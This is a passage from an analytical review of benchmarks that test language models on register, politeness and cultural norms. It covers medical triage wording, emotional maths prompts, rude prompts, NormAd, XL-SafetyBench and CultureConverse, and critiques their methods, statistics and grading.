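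The labels are open to question. In one authentic example labelled mock politeness, an interview host asks an actor whether he would play an ugly character, and the actor laughs and says of course, no problem. Some viewers would hear a good-natured yes. Zhang and colleagues report neither agreement between annotators nor a score for Chinese speakers on the same dialogues, so it is unclear whether 86 percent is below human performance or close to it.

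## The same request in a different register

Ordinary requests, like sarcasm at a barbecue, can test how well a model understands people rather than how well it writes to them. A woman might tell a health chatbot "I have irregular menstrual bleeding" or "my period is all over the place". The chatbot can adapt its wording to hers, but its advice on whether to see a doctor should be the same in both cases.

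### Counting the answers that change

In a paired-input test, evaluators write the same request in two or more registers, keep the meaning fixed, and count how often the model's answer changes. Comparing the average score in each register is not enough. In this invented example, a model judges 30 cases, each in a clinical and an everyday version:

| | Everyday version right | Everyday version wrong | Total |
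|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical version right | 19 | 5 | 24 |
| Clinical version wrong | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 24 | 6 | 30 |

Accuracy in each register: 24 / 30 = 80%

Pairs that differ in correctness: (5 + 5) / 30 = 33%

The two averages are equal, yet for ten of the 30 patients the wording determines whether the advice is right. When a model scores 80 percent in both registers, the share of such pairs could be anywhere from 0 to 40 percent. McNemar's test, a standard significance test for paired results, would not reveal the problem either. It tests whether accuracy is lower in one register, not whether individual answers change, so with five cases in each direction it would find no difference.

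Some models also change their answers when they receive an identical prompt twice. An evaluator should first measure how often this happens, since only changes beyond that rate can be due to register.

### HerHealthEval: one concern in six forms

*HerHealthEval* (Albattra, Bahgat and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to questions about menstruation, hormonal conditions and fertility, most of them from collections of online exchanges between patients and doctors. The test has 540 messages in each language, made up of 90 cases written in six forms. Five forms should carry the same clinical information: a standard version and clinical, everyday, hedged and worried rewrites. The sixth deliberately leaves out relevant details, and the model should detect that it needs to ask for them.

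In early trials, templates made the rewrites too similar, especially the clinical ones, so Albattra and colleagues added checks that the versions differed in wording but not in meaning. People then reviewed the results for meaning, register and naturalness. For French and Modern Standard Arabic, a language model drafted translations after being told to preserve meaning and register. Software checked that the translations lined up with the originals, native speakers reviewed them, and a professional medical translator checked the Arabic again for terminology and gender agreement. The researchers do not report how often reviewers disagreed or how many rewrites they rejected.

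The test uses Modern Standard Arabic instead of regional dialects to keep the terminology consistent. Modern Standard Arabic is the formal variety used in news and official writing, while people speak a dialect at home. Even the "everyday" Arabic messages are therefore more formal than what many women would type. The test also leaves out the difference between the standard variety and dialect, which may be the widest difference in register that an Arabic chatbot has to handle.

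### What the accuracy figures concealed

The model, Qwen3.5-9B, had to name the concern, choose a risk level and decide whether it needed more information. Albattra and colleagues tested it as released, then after further training in all three languages, and again after they had corrected an error in the training labels. Under-triage is the share of messages needing a doctor that the model called routine:

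| Version | Language | Risk accuracy | Under-triage | Same risk level for all six forms | Incomplete messages recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | English | 66.7% | 71.8% | 64.4% | 85.6% |
| | French | 68.5% | 63.2% | 54.4% | 81.1% |
| | Arabic | 67.4% | 63.8% | 45.6% | 88.9% |
| Further training | English | 65.5% | 71.1% | 50.0% | 0% |
| | French | 64.6% | 99.4% | 97.8% | 0% |
| | Arabic | 64.6% | 99.4% | 96.7% | 1.1% |
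| Corrected labels | English | 66.3% | 59.0% | 36.7% | 0% |
| | French | 67.7% | 57.2% | 46.7% | 0% |
| | Arabic | 68.4% | 55.8% | 42.2% | 0% |

A model that labeled every message as routine would be 64.4 percent accurate, only 2.3 points below the released model's 66.7 percent in English. After the first round of training, the model labeled almost every French and Arabic message as routine, including about 173 of the 174 that needed a doctor, but its accuracy fell by no more than four points. Its consistency rose to nearly 100 percent, because a model that gives almost every message the same label rarely changes its answer when the register changes.

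The error was in how the researchers had labelled the training data. Their rule searched for English words advising a consultation, so it found few matches in the French and Arabic translations and marked most of those cases routine. When they took each label from the English original instead, under-triage fell below that of the released model. Consistency also fell below the released model's. In English, it had already fallen and now fell further. None of the further training preserved the model's ability to notice missing details, even in an English-only version trained on four times as many incomplete examples.

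The consistency figures are also hard to interpret because a single differing label makes a case inconsistent, just as one wrong sentence fails a whole answer in LoCar. The released model named the same concern in all six English forms for 15.6 percent of cases. A model that independently gave each form the case's usual label 73 percent of the time would match on all six in about 15 percent of cases.

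The count also includes the incomplete form, for which a different answer may be correct. A figure for the five equivalent forms alone would be better evidence about register. Albattra and colleagues do not report accuracy by register, so their results do not show whether the model had more trouble with hedged, worried or everyday messages.

The risk labels in the test come from a keyword rule applied to the English answers, and no clinician checked them. The 71.8 percent therefore measures disagreement with that rule, not how many real patients the model would have put at risk. The changes between versions of one case do not depend on the labels, but they come from a single small model.

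### When the tone is part of the message

The main objection to paired tests is that a change of register can carry real information. Albattra and colleagues give "something about my cycle feels wrong" and "I'm worried because my cycle hasn't been normal for months" as an example of equivalent wording. But the first doesn't say that the bleeding is irregular, and the second adds how long the problem has lasted, which a doctor would want to know, so a model might be right to treat them differently.

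In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors respond differently when a patient's message is reworded. They had GPT-4o rewrite messages in a "colorful" tone, with words such as "really" and "very", or an uncertain one, with "maybe" and "I think". They also changed or removed the patient's gender in some cases. Three physicians read each version, and none saw two versions of the same case. The physicians decided whether the patient could manage at home, should come in, or needed a test or referral.

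On the original messages, GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority 91.7 percent of the time. Its accuracy fell by about 10 points when the tone was colorful. That drop alone does not prove the model erred, since a patient who writes that the pain "really" hurts may be in worse pain. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority recommendation was the same for both versions, which removed 9 to 27 percent of the tone comparisons. Averaged over the tone and gender rewrites, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0. (The published drop for DeepSeek-R1-32B is 14.2 points, but its drops on the three decisions average 10.9.) When patients sounded unsure, GPT-4o's accuracy on whether they should come in fell from 96.0 to 86.6 percent.

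This is good evidence that the models reacted to wording that did not change the doctors' decision. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show the versions were equivalent. A doctor might recommend a visit for both versions but want to see one patient today and the other next week. The doctors also judged messages whose tone a language model had added. In real messages, anxious wording may be more common among people who are seriously ill, and a model that had learned this would score lower here for using it. However, the drops in accuracy understate how many recommendations changed, because each answer that became right cancels one that became wrong.

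The objection is weaker for arithmetic, because a frustrated student and a calm one should get the same answer. *TEMPER* (Dokme, Reichman and Heck, 2026) rewrote 900 maths and science problems in six emotions. In one problem, Elvis drives west for 5 hours and east for 8, at 18 miles per hour, and the question is how far he is from home. The answer is 3 × 18 = 54 miles. Qwen-2.5-3B got this right in the original and in two neutral rewrites. When the problem described "a disgusting 5 hours" and "another revolting 8 hours", the model added the two distances and answered 234.

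Across 18 models, emotional wording typically lowered accuracy by 2 to 10 points. Archaic and bureaucratic versions caused no drop, so the drop seems to come from emotional content rather than unusual formality. Dokme and colleagues used a program to check that the rewrites kept every number and a language model to check for changes in meaning, and people reviewed the cases the model flagged. These checks found altered mathematics in about 1 percent of the emotional rewrites, and the team replaced them.

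Such a small error rate hardly matters when a model loses 10 points, but it does when the loss is about as small as the error rate. GPT-5.4, the newest model tested, fell from 97.0 to 95.8 percent on one set of problems. It still scored 95.8 after a second model removed the emotion from the same rewrites, so its small loss may come from the rewriting rather than the emotion. As models improve, the equivalence checks have to become more exact.

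### Rude prompts and right answers

Earlier studies of prompt politeness also used questions with fixed answers and seemed to contradict each other. In *Should We Respect LLMs?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese, and had native speakers rank them. On English exam questions, GPT-3.5 scored 60.0 percent with the politest prompt and 51.9 percent with the rudest, which called the model a scumbag. Llama 2 70B's score fell from 55.1 to 28.4 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) reported the opposite for ChatGPT-4o, which scored 80.8 percent with very polite prompts and 84.8 percent with very rude ones.

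The conflict is smaller than it looks. The GPT-4 that Yin and colleagues tested was about as accurate with the rudest prompt (76.5 percent) as with the politest (75.8), so the large losses occurred in weaker models. Dobariya and Kumar used only 50 questions, so their four-point difference amounts to two questions. They found it statistically significant by comparing ten runs of the same 50, which shows that the result is repeatable but not that it holds for other questions. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), ChatGPT-4o scored 88.7 percent on 570 questions with polite prompts and 89.0 with rude ones. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) tested three newer models and found significant effects in only a few humanities subjects, and much smaller effects when it combined the subjects.

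In Japanese, a user can change the register with a single suffix. Sato (2024), in *The Honorific Effect*, asked six models to explain the conservation of momentum, addressing them in 14 ways and repeating each prompt 50 times. ChatGPT 3.5 confused momentum with energy in 50 answers, while the other five models never did. The paper gives this as 50 out of 900, but 14 × 50 is 700, so the error rate was about 7 percent. The model made the mistake most often when addressed with *kun*, used for boys and young men, and *sensei*, used for teachers and doctors, with 10 errors for each. These two suffixes express very different levels of respect, so the errors do not suggest that the model explained physics better to people who showed it more respect. Most of the other measures concern length, style and keywords, not accuracy.

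### PLUM: prompt tone in three languages

Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, also scored the writing and not its correctness. Their collection, PLUM, has 500 prompts each in English, Hindi and Spanish, in five tones based on the work of Brown and Levinson and later research on impoliteness. For quantum entanglement, the tones are:

- friendly: "Could you please help me understand how quantum entanglement works?"
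- apologetic: "I am sorry to bother you, but could you explain" it?
- mocking: "Seriously? You don't already know" how it works?
- belittling: "You probably do not even understand" it, "but explain it anyway"
- command: "Explain quantum entanglement."

Five models answered each prompt with no earlier conversation, after a polite one and after a rude one, giving 22,500 responses. The score averages eight automatic measures, including coherence, readability and toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect size, eta squared, is the share of the variation in scores that each factor accounts for:

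| Language | Tone of the prompt | Tone of the earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|
| English | 7.8% (not significant) | 11.1% (p = 0.019) |
| Hindi | 5.2% (not significant) | 2.8% (not significant) |
| Spanish | 24.5% (p = 0.001) | 3.0% (not significant) |

Mehta and colleagues conclude that English works best with courteous or direct prompts, Hindi with deferential ones and Spanish with assertive ones. Their tests support only the claim about Spanish. In English, the tone of the earlier conversation mattered more than the tone of the prompt, though a polite history raised the score by just 0.030 over a rude one.

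The next table gives each model's best tone, with the difference between its best and worst tones in brackets:

| Model | English | Hindi | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | Belittling (0.049) | Command (0.153) | Mocking (0.130) |
| GPT-4o Mini | Command (0.069) | Friendly (0.056) | Mocking (0.107) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Friendly (0.053) | Apologetic (0.057) | Mocking (0.038) |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Command (0.076) | Belittling (0.056) | Mocking (0.060) |
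| Llama 3 | Mocking (0.069) | Apologetic (0.124) | Mocking (0.093) |

Mehta and colleagues call Llama the most sensitive to tone and GPT the most robust, but in English the two models' scores have the same range across tones, and DeepSeek's have a larger one. The figures for individual models are also rough. For example, DeepSeek's score for mocking prompts in Spanish is 0.643 in the main results but averages 0.56 in the detailed results.

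The detailed results also show where the Spanish effect comes from. Mocking prompts scored 0.068 higher than friendly ones overall. On one of the eight measures, "depth", which estimates how widely an answer ranges over topics, they averaged 0.555 against 0.075. Since depth makes up an eighth of the score, its contribution is:

(0.555 − 0.075) / 8 = 0.060

So nearly all of the Spanish advantage comes from this one measure. The questions' topics could have affected it, because the instructions asked annotators to vary the topics within each set of 100 prompts, not to write the same question in all five tones. Repeating the experiment with matched questions and checking whether the answers were correct would show whether rude prompts in Spanish get better answers.

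## Politeness and social norms in open conversation

PLUM varied the user's manners and scored the model's answer. Tests of social norms instead measure whether a model knows, or follows, the manners of a particular place. An evaluator can describe what somebody did at dinner and ask the model whether it was acceptable, or offer several replies and ask which one fits. She can also give the model an ordinary task without mentioning the norm and check whether the response breaks it. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another on the same norm.

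### Judging an act: NormAd

At a dinner party at his friend Tom's house, Michael finishes everything on his plate to show how much he enjoyed the meal. In Egypt this counts as a mistake, according to Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2025), in *NormAd*, because a guest should leave a little food as a sign of abundance. Their benchmark has 2,633 such stories covering 75 countries, and the model has to say whether the behaviour was acceptable, unacceptable or neutral. The stories never mention a country. The prompt supplies that context separately, at one of three levels:

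| Context | What the prompt adds to Michael's story |
|---|---|
| Country | Egypt |
| Country and value | Egypt, plus respect and appreciation for the host's effort in preparing the meal |
| Rule of thumb | Guests should leave a small amount of food on the plate |

When a model is given the rule of thumb, the task requires no knowledge of Egypt, only recognizing that an empty plate breaks the rule. Even so, the best models scored below 82 percent, while people scored above 95 percent in a small comparison. When given the country and value instead, the best models scored below 60 percent and people scored above 90 percent. Guessing among the three answers would score about 33 percent.

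The value is a weaker hint than it looks, because someone who didn't know the custom could easily conclude that a clean plate shows appreciation. Naming the country did not reliably help either. *NormAd* (2024), an earlier version, reports F1 scores for Llama 2 70B of 0.47 with no context, 0.17 with the country and 0.62 with the rule. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both false alarms and misses. Llama 2 is several generations old, so these scores are weak evidence about current models.

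Models did better on acceptable behaviour than on violations or neutral cases, much as the small models in DivanBench approved of too many Persian scenes. The neutral label may account for some of the errors. In one item set in Mexico, Alex offers part of his lunch to a friend who turns up unexpectedly. The correct answer is "neutral" because the story is unrelated to the attached rule, which is about complimenting food. A model that answered "acceptable" would be marked wrong, though few Mexicans would disagree with it.

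The norms come from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website based on community interviews, and GPT-4 Turbo turned them into stories. Annotators from the US, Mexico and India then compared a sample of 300 items with the Atlas. They could confirm that Michael's story matched the entry for Egypt, but not that an Egyptian host would mind what he did.

### Choosing a reply: Culturally-Aware Conversations

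*Culturally-Aware Conversations* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2025) tests how models choose words rather than how they judge behaviour. In one item, a friend asks somebody who has failed an exam what changed afterwards. The prompt names the country and the relationship, and the model picks the most suitable of five replies, all about a better study routine. In the proudest reply, the speaker boasts of "a superior study routine" and is sure of passing every future exam. In a humble one, the speaker says that the failure was a reminder to work even more diligently.

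The benchmark has 48 conversations, one for each combination of six situations and eight relationships. Three annotators from each of eight countries chose the reply they found most appropriate. Because people within a country differ, Havaldar and colleagues accept a range of replies, numbered 1 to 5 along the scale:

accepted range = mean choice ± 0.674 × standard deviation

They then round both ends to whole numbers. If choices followed a bell curve, this range would cover the middle half of them. With three annotators it can behave strangely, as these invented cases show:

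| Annotators' choices | Range | Accepted replies | Chance of guessing right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 to 2 | 2 | 20% |
| 2, 3, 3 | 2.3 to 3.1 | 2 and 3 | 40% |
| 1, 3, 5 | 1.7 to 4.3 | 2, 3 and 4 | 60% |

In the last case, the answer key marks replies 1 and 5 as wrong, although two of the three annotators chose them, and marks 2 and 4 as correct, although nobody chose them. A model also scores higher by chance in countries where annotators disagree.

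Five models averaged 64 percent accuracy for the US and the Netherlands, 52 percent for Japan and South Korea, and 49 percent for India. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 71 percent of the American items right and 46 percent of the Japanese ones. Havaldar and colleagues conclude that models adapt best to Western norms. The pattern is plausible, but the gap between the US and India is about seven conversations out of 48, and differences in annotator agreement could explain part of it. The benchmark is entirely in English, so the items for Japan never require an honorific.

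Purpose-written test items are tidier than real conversation, and a recent model still scores higher on them than on items based on sitcom dialogue. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) gave Gemini 3.5 Flash multiple-choice questions about humour, irony and remarks that imply more than they state, with the model's built-in reasoning off or at a minimum. In English, it averaged 99 percent on the purpose-written items and 87 percent on the sitcom items. The Chinese scores were 96 and 90 percent. PILAPS tests interpretation rather than politeness, but NormAd and Culturally-Aware Conversations use the same kind of short, purpose-written item.

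### Cultural Compass: norms for people and norms for chatbots

A chatbot has no plate, so the Egyptian custom can't bind it directly. It can still give a guest bad advice about the custom. Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Compass*, build this difference into a taxonomy that describes each norm along six dimensions:

| Group | Dimension | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual frame | Cultural context | A country, or a larger or smaller culture |
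| | Situational context | General, or tied to a situation |
| | Interactional context | Between people, between a person and an AI, or both |
| Norm specification | Domain of conduct | Behaviour, belief or language |
| | Mode of articulation | A command or a description of what people do |
| Mechanism of enforcement | Basis of adherence | Law or informal social pressure |

A Sudanese norm about arriving on time for gatherings applies only between people, but a Canadian norm against bringing up someone's wealth, relationships or politics uninvited also applies to chatbots, because they can ask intrusive questions.

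Cheng and colleagues used the taxonomy to look for violations of NormAd's norms in open-ended responses:

1. For each norm, they created 40 prompts, covering four purposes (such as asking for a recommendation or a piece of writing), five ways of involving the norm, and versions with and without the country. One of the five ways is a control, in which the norm is irrelevant.
2. The tested model responded to each prompt.
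3. A language model identified which norms were relevant to the prompt.
4. A second language model checked whether the response broke them, either by misleading the user about how people should treat one another or by treating the user badly itself.

The violation rates were:

| Model | Norms between people, country not named | Norms between people, country named | Norms for the AI, country not named | Norms for the AI, country named |
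|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 7% | 5% | 6% |

All three models broke norms less often for Western countries such as the US, the UK and Sweden than for China or South Korea. Violation rates also varied with the user's purpose and with whether the norm was general or tied to a situation. Naming the country helped Gemini with norms between people, but it did not help the other two models with them.

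A violation is hard to interpret when the prompt omits the country. A response to someone who might live anywhere can break a Chinese norm without being a mistake, just as an English reply in TaarofBench could satisfy the Persian norm by coincidence. The ranking of the models is also provisional, because people have not yet checked the two judges' decisions. The results are most useful as a demonstration of the method, which is how Cheng and colleagues present them.

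### XL-SafetyBench: a problem the user has not noticed

Many people in Türkiye consider it disrespectful to throw bread away. In the Turkish part of *XL-SafetyBench*, a user who is unaware of this mentions such a plan as a passing detail in a larger request. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *XL-SafetyBench*, test whether the model points out the problem while helping with the main task. Their cultural benchmark covers 20 sensitivities in each of ten countries, with five scenarios for each, in the local language. Native speakers made the final selection. (A separate part of the suite tests resistance to harmful requests.)

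The score is the share of relevant responses that explicitly recognize the sensitivity. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average, 76.1 percent, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 72.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 68.2, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 11.5. Averaged over ten leading models, recognition was highest for the US (69.5 percent) and lowest for Türkiye (38.5) and India (37.7). GPT-5.2 graded the responses, and its grades matched those of human annotators on 87.6 percent of a sample (kappa 0.75).

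Choi and colleagues also gave the models short messages in which the problematic plan was the main subject. Average recognition was 83.2 percent for these and 49.9 percent for the longer scenarios, and every model did worse on the longer ones. Even if the models recognized nothing in a long scenario that they had missed in the short message, they lost a large share of what they knew:

(83.2 − 49.9) / 83.2 ≈ 40%

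This is the best evidence here that a test which draws attention to a norm overstates how often a model will apply it. CAPRI's results for measurement units showed a similar gap.

Training on local text did not solve the problem, as most of the 27 models built for particular countries recognized fewer than 15 percent of the problems, and several recognized none. Prompts in English raised recognition for the non-European languages and lowered it for the European ones. In TaarofBench, by contrast, prompts in Persian greatly improved performance. The tasks may explain the difference. Noticing a detail in a long Hindi request depends on reading Hindi well, whereas a model may be more likely to produce a ritual refusal when prompted in the language in which people practice the ritual.

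One of the six categories covers hierarchy, forms of address and deference, but it accounts for only 15 of the 100 scenarios per country, which Choi and colleagues consider too few for reliable results by category. Models also earn credit for giving a warning rather than for being tactful. A model that suggested giving the bread to a neighbour without mentioning the custom would have prevented the offence but could still fail.

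### CultureConverse: taboos over several turns

In longer conversations, a user reveals the relevant facts bit by bit. *CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulates this for ten countries in East and Southeast Asia and 58 groups within them. GPT-5 mini plays the user and discloses the situation in three to five stages. The assistant sees only the conversation. GPT-5 mini then judges the conversation using a hidden list of taboos and success criteria. It scores helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from 1 to 5, and marks the conversation "clean" if the assistant broke none of the listed taboos or safety rules. The researchers ran 14,610 conversations with each of 18 models, half in English and half in local languages.

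In one conversation, a Chinese Malaysian father negotiates with a hotel over space for a tea ceremony at his child's wedding. The hidden taboos include burning incense indoors at a hotel banquet. The assistant drafts contract terms, and in his third message the father complains that it "missed fire safety for incense". The judge gave the assistant 5 for helpfulness and 4 for harmlessness, even though the user had to raise a point the assistant should have inferred.

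Another conversation shows how an assistant can avoid taboos without knowing them. A Singaporean woman who works nights has to hold funeral rites for her mother in a small flat. The listed taboos include bright colours, loud music and chopsticks standing upright in rice. In most of her later messages, she asks for a printable page and a PDF, so the assistant has few chances to recommend any of these things. The assistant scored 5 for harmlessness.

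Six models took part in both this test and XL-SafetyBench:

| Model | Recognized the problem, XL-SafetyBench | Clean conversations, CultureConverse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.6% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 42.8% | 87.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 25.4% | 79.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 13.8% | 74.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.5% | 80.1% |

Llama 4 Maverick recognized far fewer problems than Gemini 3 Flash but had more clean conversations. The two tests use different taboos and have only Indonesia, Japan and South Korea in common, but Gemini's lead in recognition is just as large in those three countries (73 percent to 14 percent). Llama was also the least helpful of the 18 models, and an assistant that gives little advice has fewer chances to offend. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a model understands local norms.

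The quality scores may also be biased, because the judge, GPT-5 mini, rated itself and related models. It ranked first with an average of 4.28, followed by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, while the best model from another company scored 3.82. Tan and colleagues checked the judge against 42 human annotators and found that 90.1 percent of its scores were within one point of the human consensus. This is a lenient standard on a five-point scale, since a judge that always gave 4 would be within a point of anything from 3 to 5. The annotators also rated conversations in which the assistant had received the hidden guidance, so the check can't show whether GPT-5 mini favoured its own family in the real test.

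### Free writing: preferred, but more distant

None of these benchmarks compares a model's choice of politeness strategies with what people write. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) makes this comparison using 208 English scenarios in which someone asks for an opinion on something, such as a poem. The prompt gives the speaker's true opinion, from zero to three hearts, and in most cases a goal, such as giving accurate feedback or making the poet feel good. People and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) wrote replies. Another 156 people then compared human and model replies, without knowing the source in advance, and preferred the model's in 66 percent of trials.

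The models still used more negative politeness than people did when the speaker liked the work. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao, 2026), a thesis based on the same study, gives examples. For a poem worth two hearts out of three, where the goal was to be informative, a person wrote "I think your poem has merit and it's pretty good". A model wrote that it liked most of the poem but added that "there's definitely room for improvement in a few places". Brown and Levinson's theory predicts such caution for criticism, but praise threatens the poet's face much less.

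Zhao and Hawkins worry that listeners will take hedged praise for disapproval. They did not test this, and the mix of strategies in preferred replies did not differ significantly from the mix in rejected ones. The raters were also judging replies to other people's poems, and may have picked whichever reply sounded nicer. The human writers were paid participants in the US or UK who quickly wrote a few lines, so beating them is a modest achievement. The study does show that a preference score can rise while a model's manner becomes less like that of human speakers. The thesis drops the phrase "fundamental misalignment" and treats the difference as information for developers who want to choose a manner deliberately. This seems the better interpretation, at least until someone measures how recipients understand the hedges.

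### Whether good judges are good speakers

If models that judged manners well also wrote politely, evaluators could rely on easy-to-run tests such as NormAd. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) compared how well models judge and produce language on the same items, but none of the items tested politeness, so the evidence is indirect. One task used questions with false assumptions, such as "How old is the current king of France?". To answer well, a model had to challenge the assumption, but to judge well it only had to notice whether a given reply did so. On one set of these questions, Mistral 7B challenged the assumption in about 2 percent of its own replies but correctly judged more than 30 percent of the replies it was shown.

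Many of the 14 models were better judges than speakers, especially the smaller ones. Two of the strongest, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed the reverse on a task about choosing between words such as "a" and "the". They always picked the right word themselves, but their accuracy as judges was 14 and 18 points lower, respectively.

GPT-4o's results seem to link the two abilities, but the link may come from a judge that overlooks its own mistakes, the problem that Jeong and colleagues' Korean judges had with *hapsyo*. In one set of questions with false assumptions, GPT-4o had replied well in 97 percent of the cases it judged correctly and in 3 percent of those it judged wrongly. The same figures would result if it was grading its own replies and labelled nearly all of them as challenging the assumption, because it would then be right whenever the reply was good and wrong whenever the reply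 was bad. Its overall accuracy in the two roles was similar, which is consistent with this explanation.

A direct test for politeness would be easy to set up because Cheng and colleagues already use NormAd's norms. An evaluator could ask a model to judge whether Michael's empty plate is polite, ask the same model for advice before a dinner in Cairo, and compare the results for each norm.

### Claude's warmth in Arabic

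Developers can study real conversations as well as the invented situations that benchmarks rely on. In July 2026, news outlets reported that Claude is friendlier in Arabic. *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* (Tran, 2026) describes the study behind the reports, which covered more than 300,000 anonymized conversations with three Claude models in 20 languages during two weeks in May. The study compared Claude across languages and versions, not with competitors' models, although the article's subheading contrasts Claude in Arabic with "other language models".

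Anthropic, Claude's developer, ran the study and placed responses on four scales. On the warmth-to-rigor scale, Claude leaned most towards warmth in Arabic and Hindi and most towards rigor in English and Russian. Warmth here includes humour, playfulness and affirmation as well as polite phrasing. *One Model, Many Personalities*, a newsletter by hilaryan, reports that Anthropic controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, so the difference probably does not come only from what Arabic speakers ask about. It adds that Claude was most deferential in Arabic. The four scales capture only about 15 percent of the remaining variation, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*.

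These results describe a tendency but don't compare it with a norm. Claude may be adapting to what Arabic speakers expect or reproducing the tone of its Arabic training text, and the scores don't show which. Arabic speakers also live in many countries with different manners. Rigor in this study includes challenging assumptions and correcting details, so a lean towards warmth could reduce substance as well as change tone, if it makes Claude less likely to point out users' mistakes in Arabic conversations.

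### Should a model adapt to a presumed culture?

Most of these benchmarks count adaptation as success, but Rao and colleagues call it an open question how far models need to adapt. *Meta-Cultural Competence* (Saha, Pandey and Choudhury, 2025) points out that researchers can define and measure "cultural awareness" in many ways.

Countries are poor substitutes for cultures. CultureConverse includes seven groups in Malaysia alone, and an assistant that knew only "Malaysian" customs could offend the father planning the tea ceremony. Havaldar and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both acknowledge using nationality as a stand-in for culture. Training can make the problem worse. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that models trained only on answers to a values survey can homogenize cultural norms, and proposed adding written accounts of customs, including NormAd's.

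Defenders of country labels can argue that a rough guide is better than applying an American default to everyone. This is true for widely shared norms, such as polite endings in a Korean business letter, but much less so for how a family conducts a wedding. Labels for smaller groups are more accurate on average but more open to the objection that they stereotype people. Tan and colleagues accept that explicit labels make minorities visible at the risk of turning a varied community into a stereotype.

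Inferring a user's identity is riskier than relying on what the user has stated. A model that offers a Hindu kinship word based on the name Arnab Roy may have the right word for his aunt, but it has also guessed his religion. If it then assumes that he wants more deference or avoids certain food, he may reasonably object, and he may never learn why the answer changed. Rao and colleagues favour letting users supply their own cultural context. This gives users control, but it won't help the user in XL-SafetyBench who doesn't know that there is a problem with the bread. In such cases, a model can mention the custom and let the user decide. This requires information about where the event takes place, but not about who the user is.

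A model also can't always decline to adapt, since Korean and Bangla grammar require choosing a politeness level. But it can usually base that choice on the language and the situation, without guessing anyone's ethnicity or religion.

Another objection is that people may not want a machine to perform deference. An Iranian who offers a friend the front seat expects a ritual refusal, but may find the same ritual tiresome from a navigation app. Cheng and colleagues cite research showing that people relax some norms, such as reciprocity, when they deal with AI, and that what they want from it varies between cultures. They also note that some users may expect more deference from a machine than from a person. The objection is strong for a model's own replies to a user, but has little force when the model drafts a letter to Kenji Tanaka, because Tanaka will judge the sender by ordinary Japanese standards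 regardless of who or what wrote it.

TaarofBench gives the model human roles, such as an employee or a friend, so its scores apply more to drafting and role-play than to how an assistant speaks as itself. Evidence on the latter would come from letting Iranian, Korean or Bangladeshi users try several versions of an assistant, including a plain one, and asking which they prefer. The violation rates in Cultural Compass and Claude's warmth scores in Arabic don't measure that preference.

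## How the eight cases compare, and how failures drop out of scores

The scores from these tests are not comparable, because a percentage of correct pronouns and a percentage of recognized taboos measure different things. Their designs are easier to compare, so the table does that for one test from each of the eight preceding sections. "Norm" here means the standard used to judge whether an answer is right.

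| Case | What varies | Who supplies the norm | How the model answers | Who grades | What the headline score hid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement units: CAPRI | Cues to the user's country | A list of each country's units | A number and a unit | A script | Wrong numbers with the right unit |
| Localized instructions: Marco-Bench-MIF | Language, names and setting | The prompt | Free text | A program | Wording that does not suit the reader |
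| Translation: Havaldar and colleagues | Target language and instructions | Native speakers' politeness ratings | A translation | A trained scorer for each language | Lost politeness, which standard quality metrics did not penalize |
| Korean speech levels: LoCar | The assigned level | The prompt | Free text | A program and three LLM judges | With judges alone, *haeyo* answers that passed as *hapsyo* |
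| Bangla address: BanglaSocialBench | Age, setting, tone, purpose and gender | Bangladeshi annotators | A letter | An answer key | Errors when an elder addresses someone younger |
| Persian taarof: TaarofBench | Whether taarof is due | Academic sources and native reviewers | The next turn of a conversation | GPT-4, with the expected behaviour | In a politeness classifier's score, most breaches of the norm |
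| Register of a request: HerHealthEval | The user's wording | A keyword rule for medical risk | Labels | An answer key | Nearly all French and Arabic messages that needed a doctor |
| Norms in conversation: XL-SafetyBench | Country, and how prominent the problem is | Native speakers | Free text | GPT-5.2 | Results on address and deference, which had too few items |

Only BanglaSocialBench, TaarofBench and XL-SafetyBench require the model to work out a social expectation from the situation, and in BanglaSocialBench the model only has to choose a lettered answer. The entries in the last column have several causes, most of which would remain with a better model or a larger benchmark.

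### No items, or too few

None of the requirements in Marco-Bench-MIF concern the reader of the reply. A model could be rude in every answer without losing a point, and reanalyzing the results would not reveal the rudeness.

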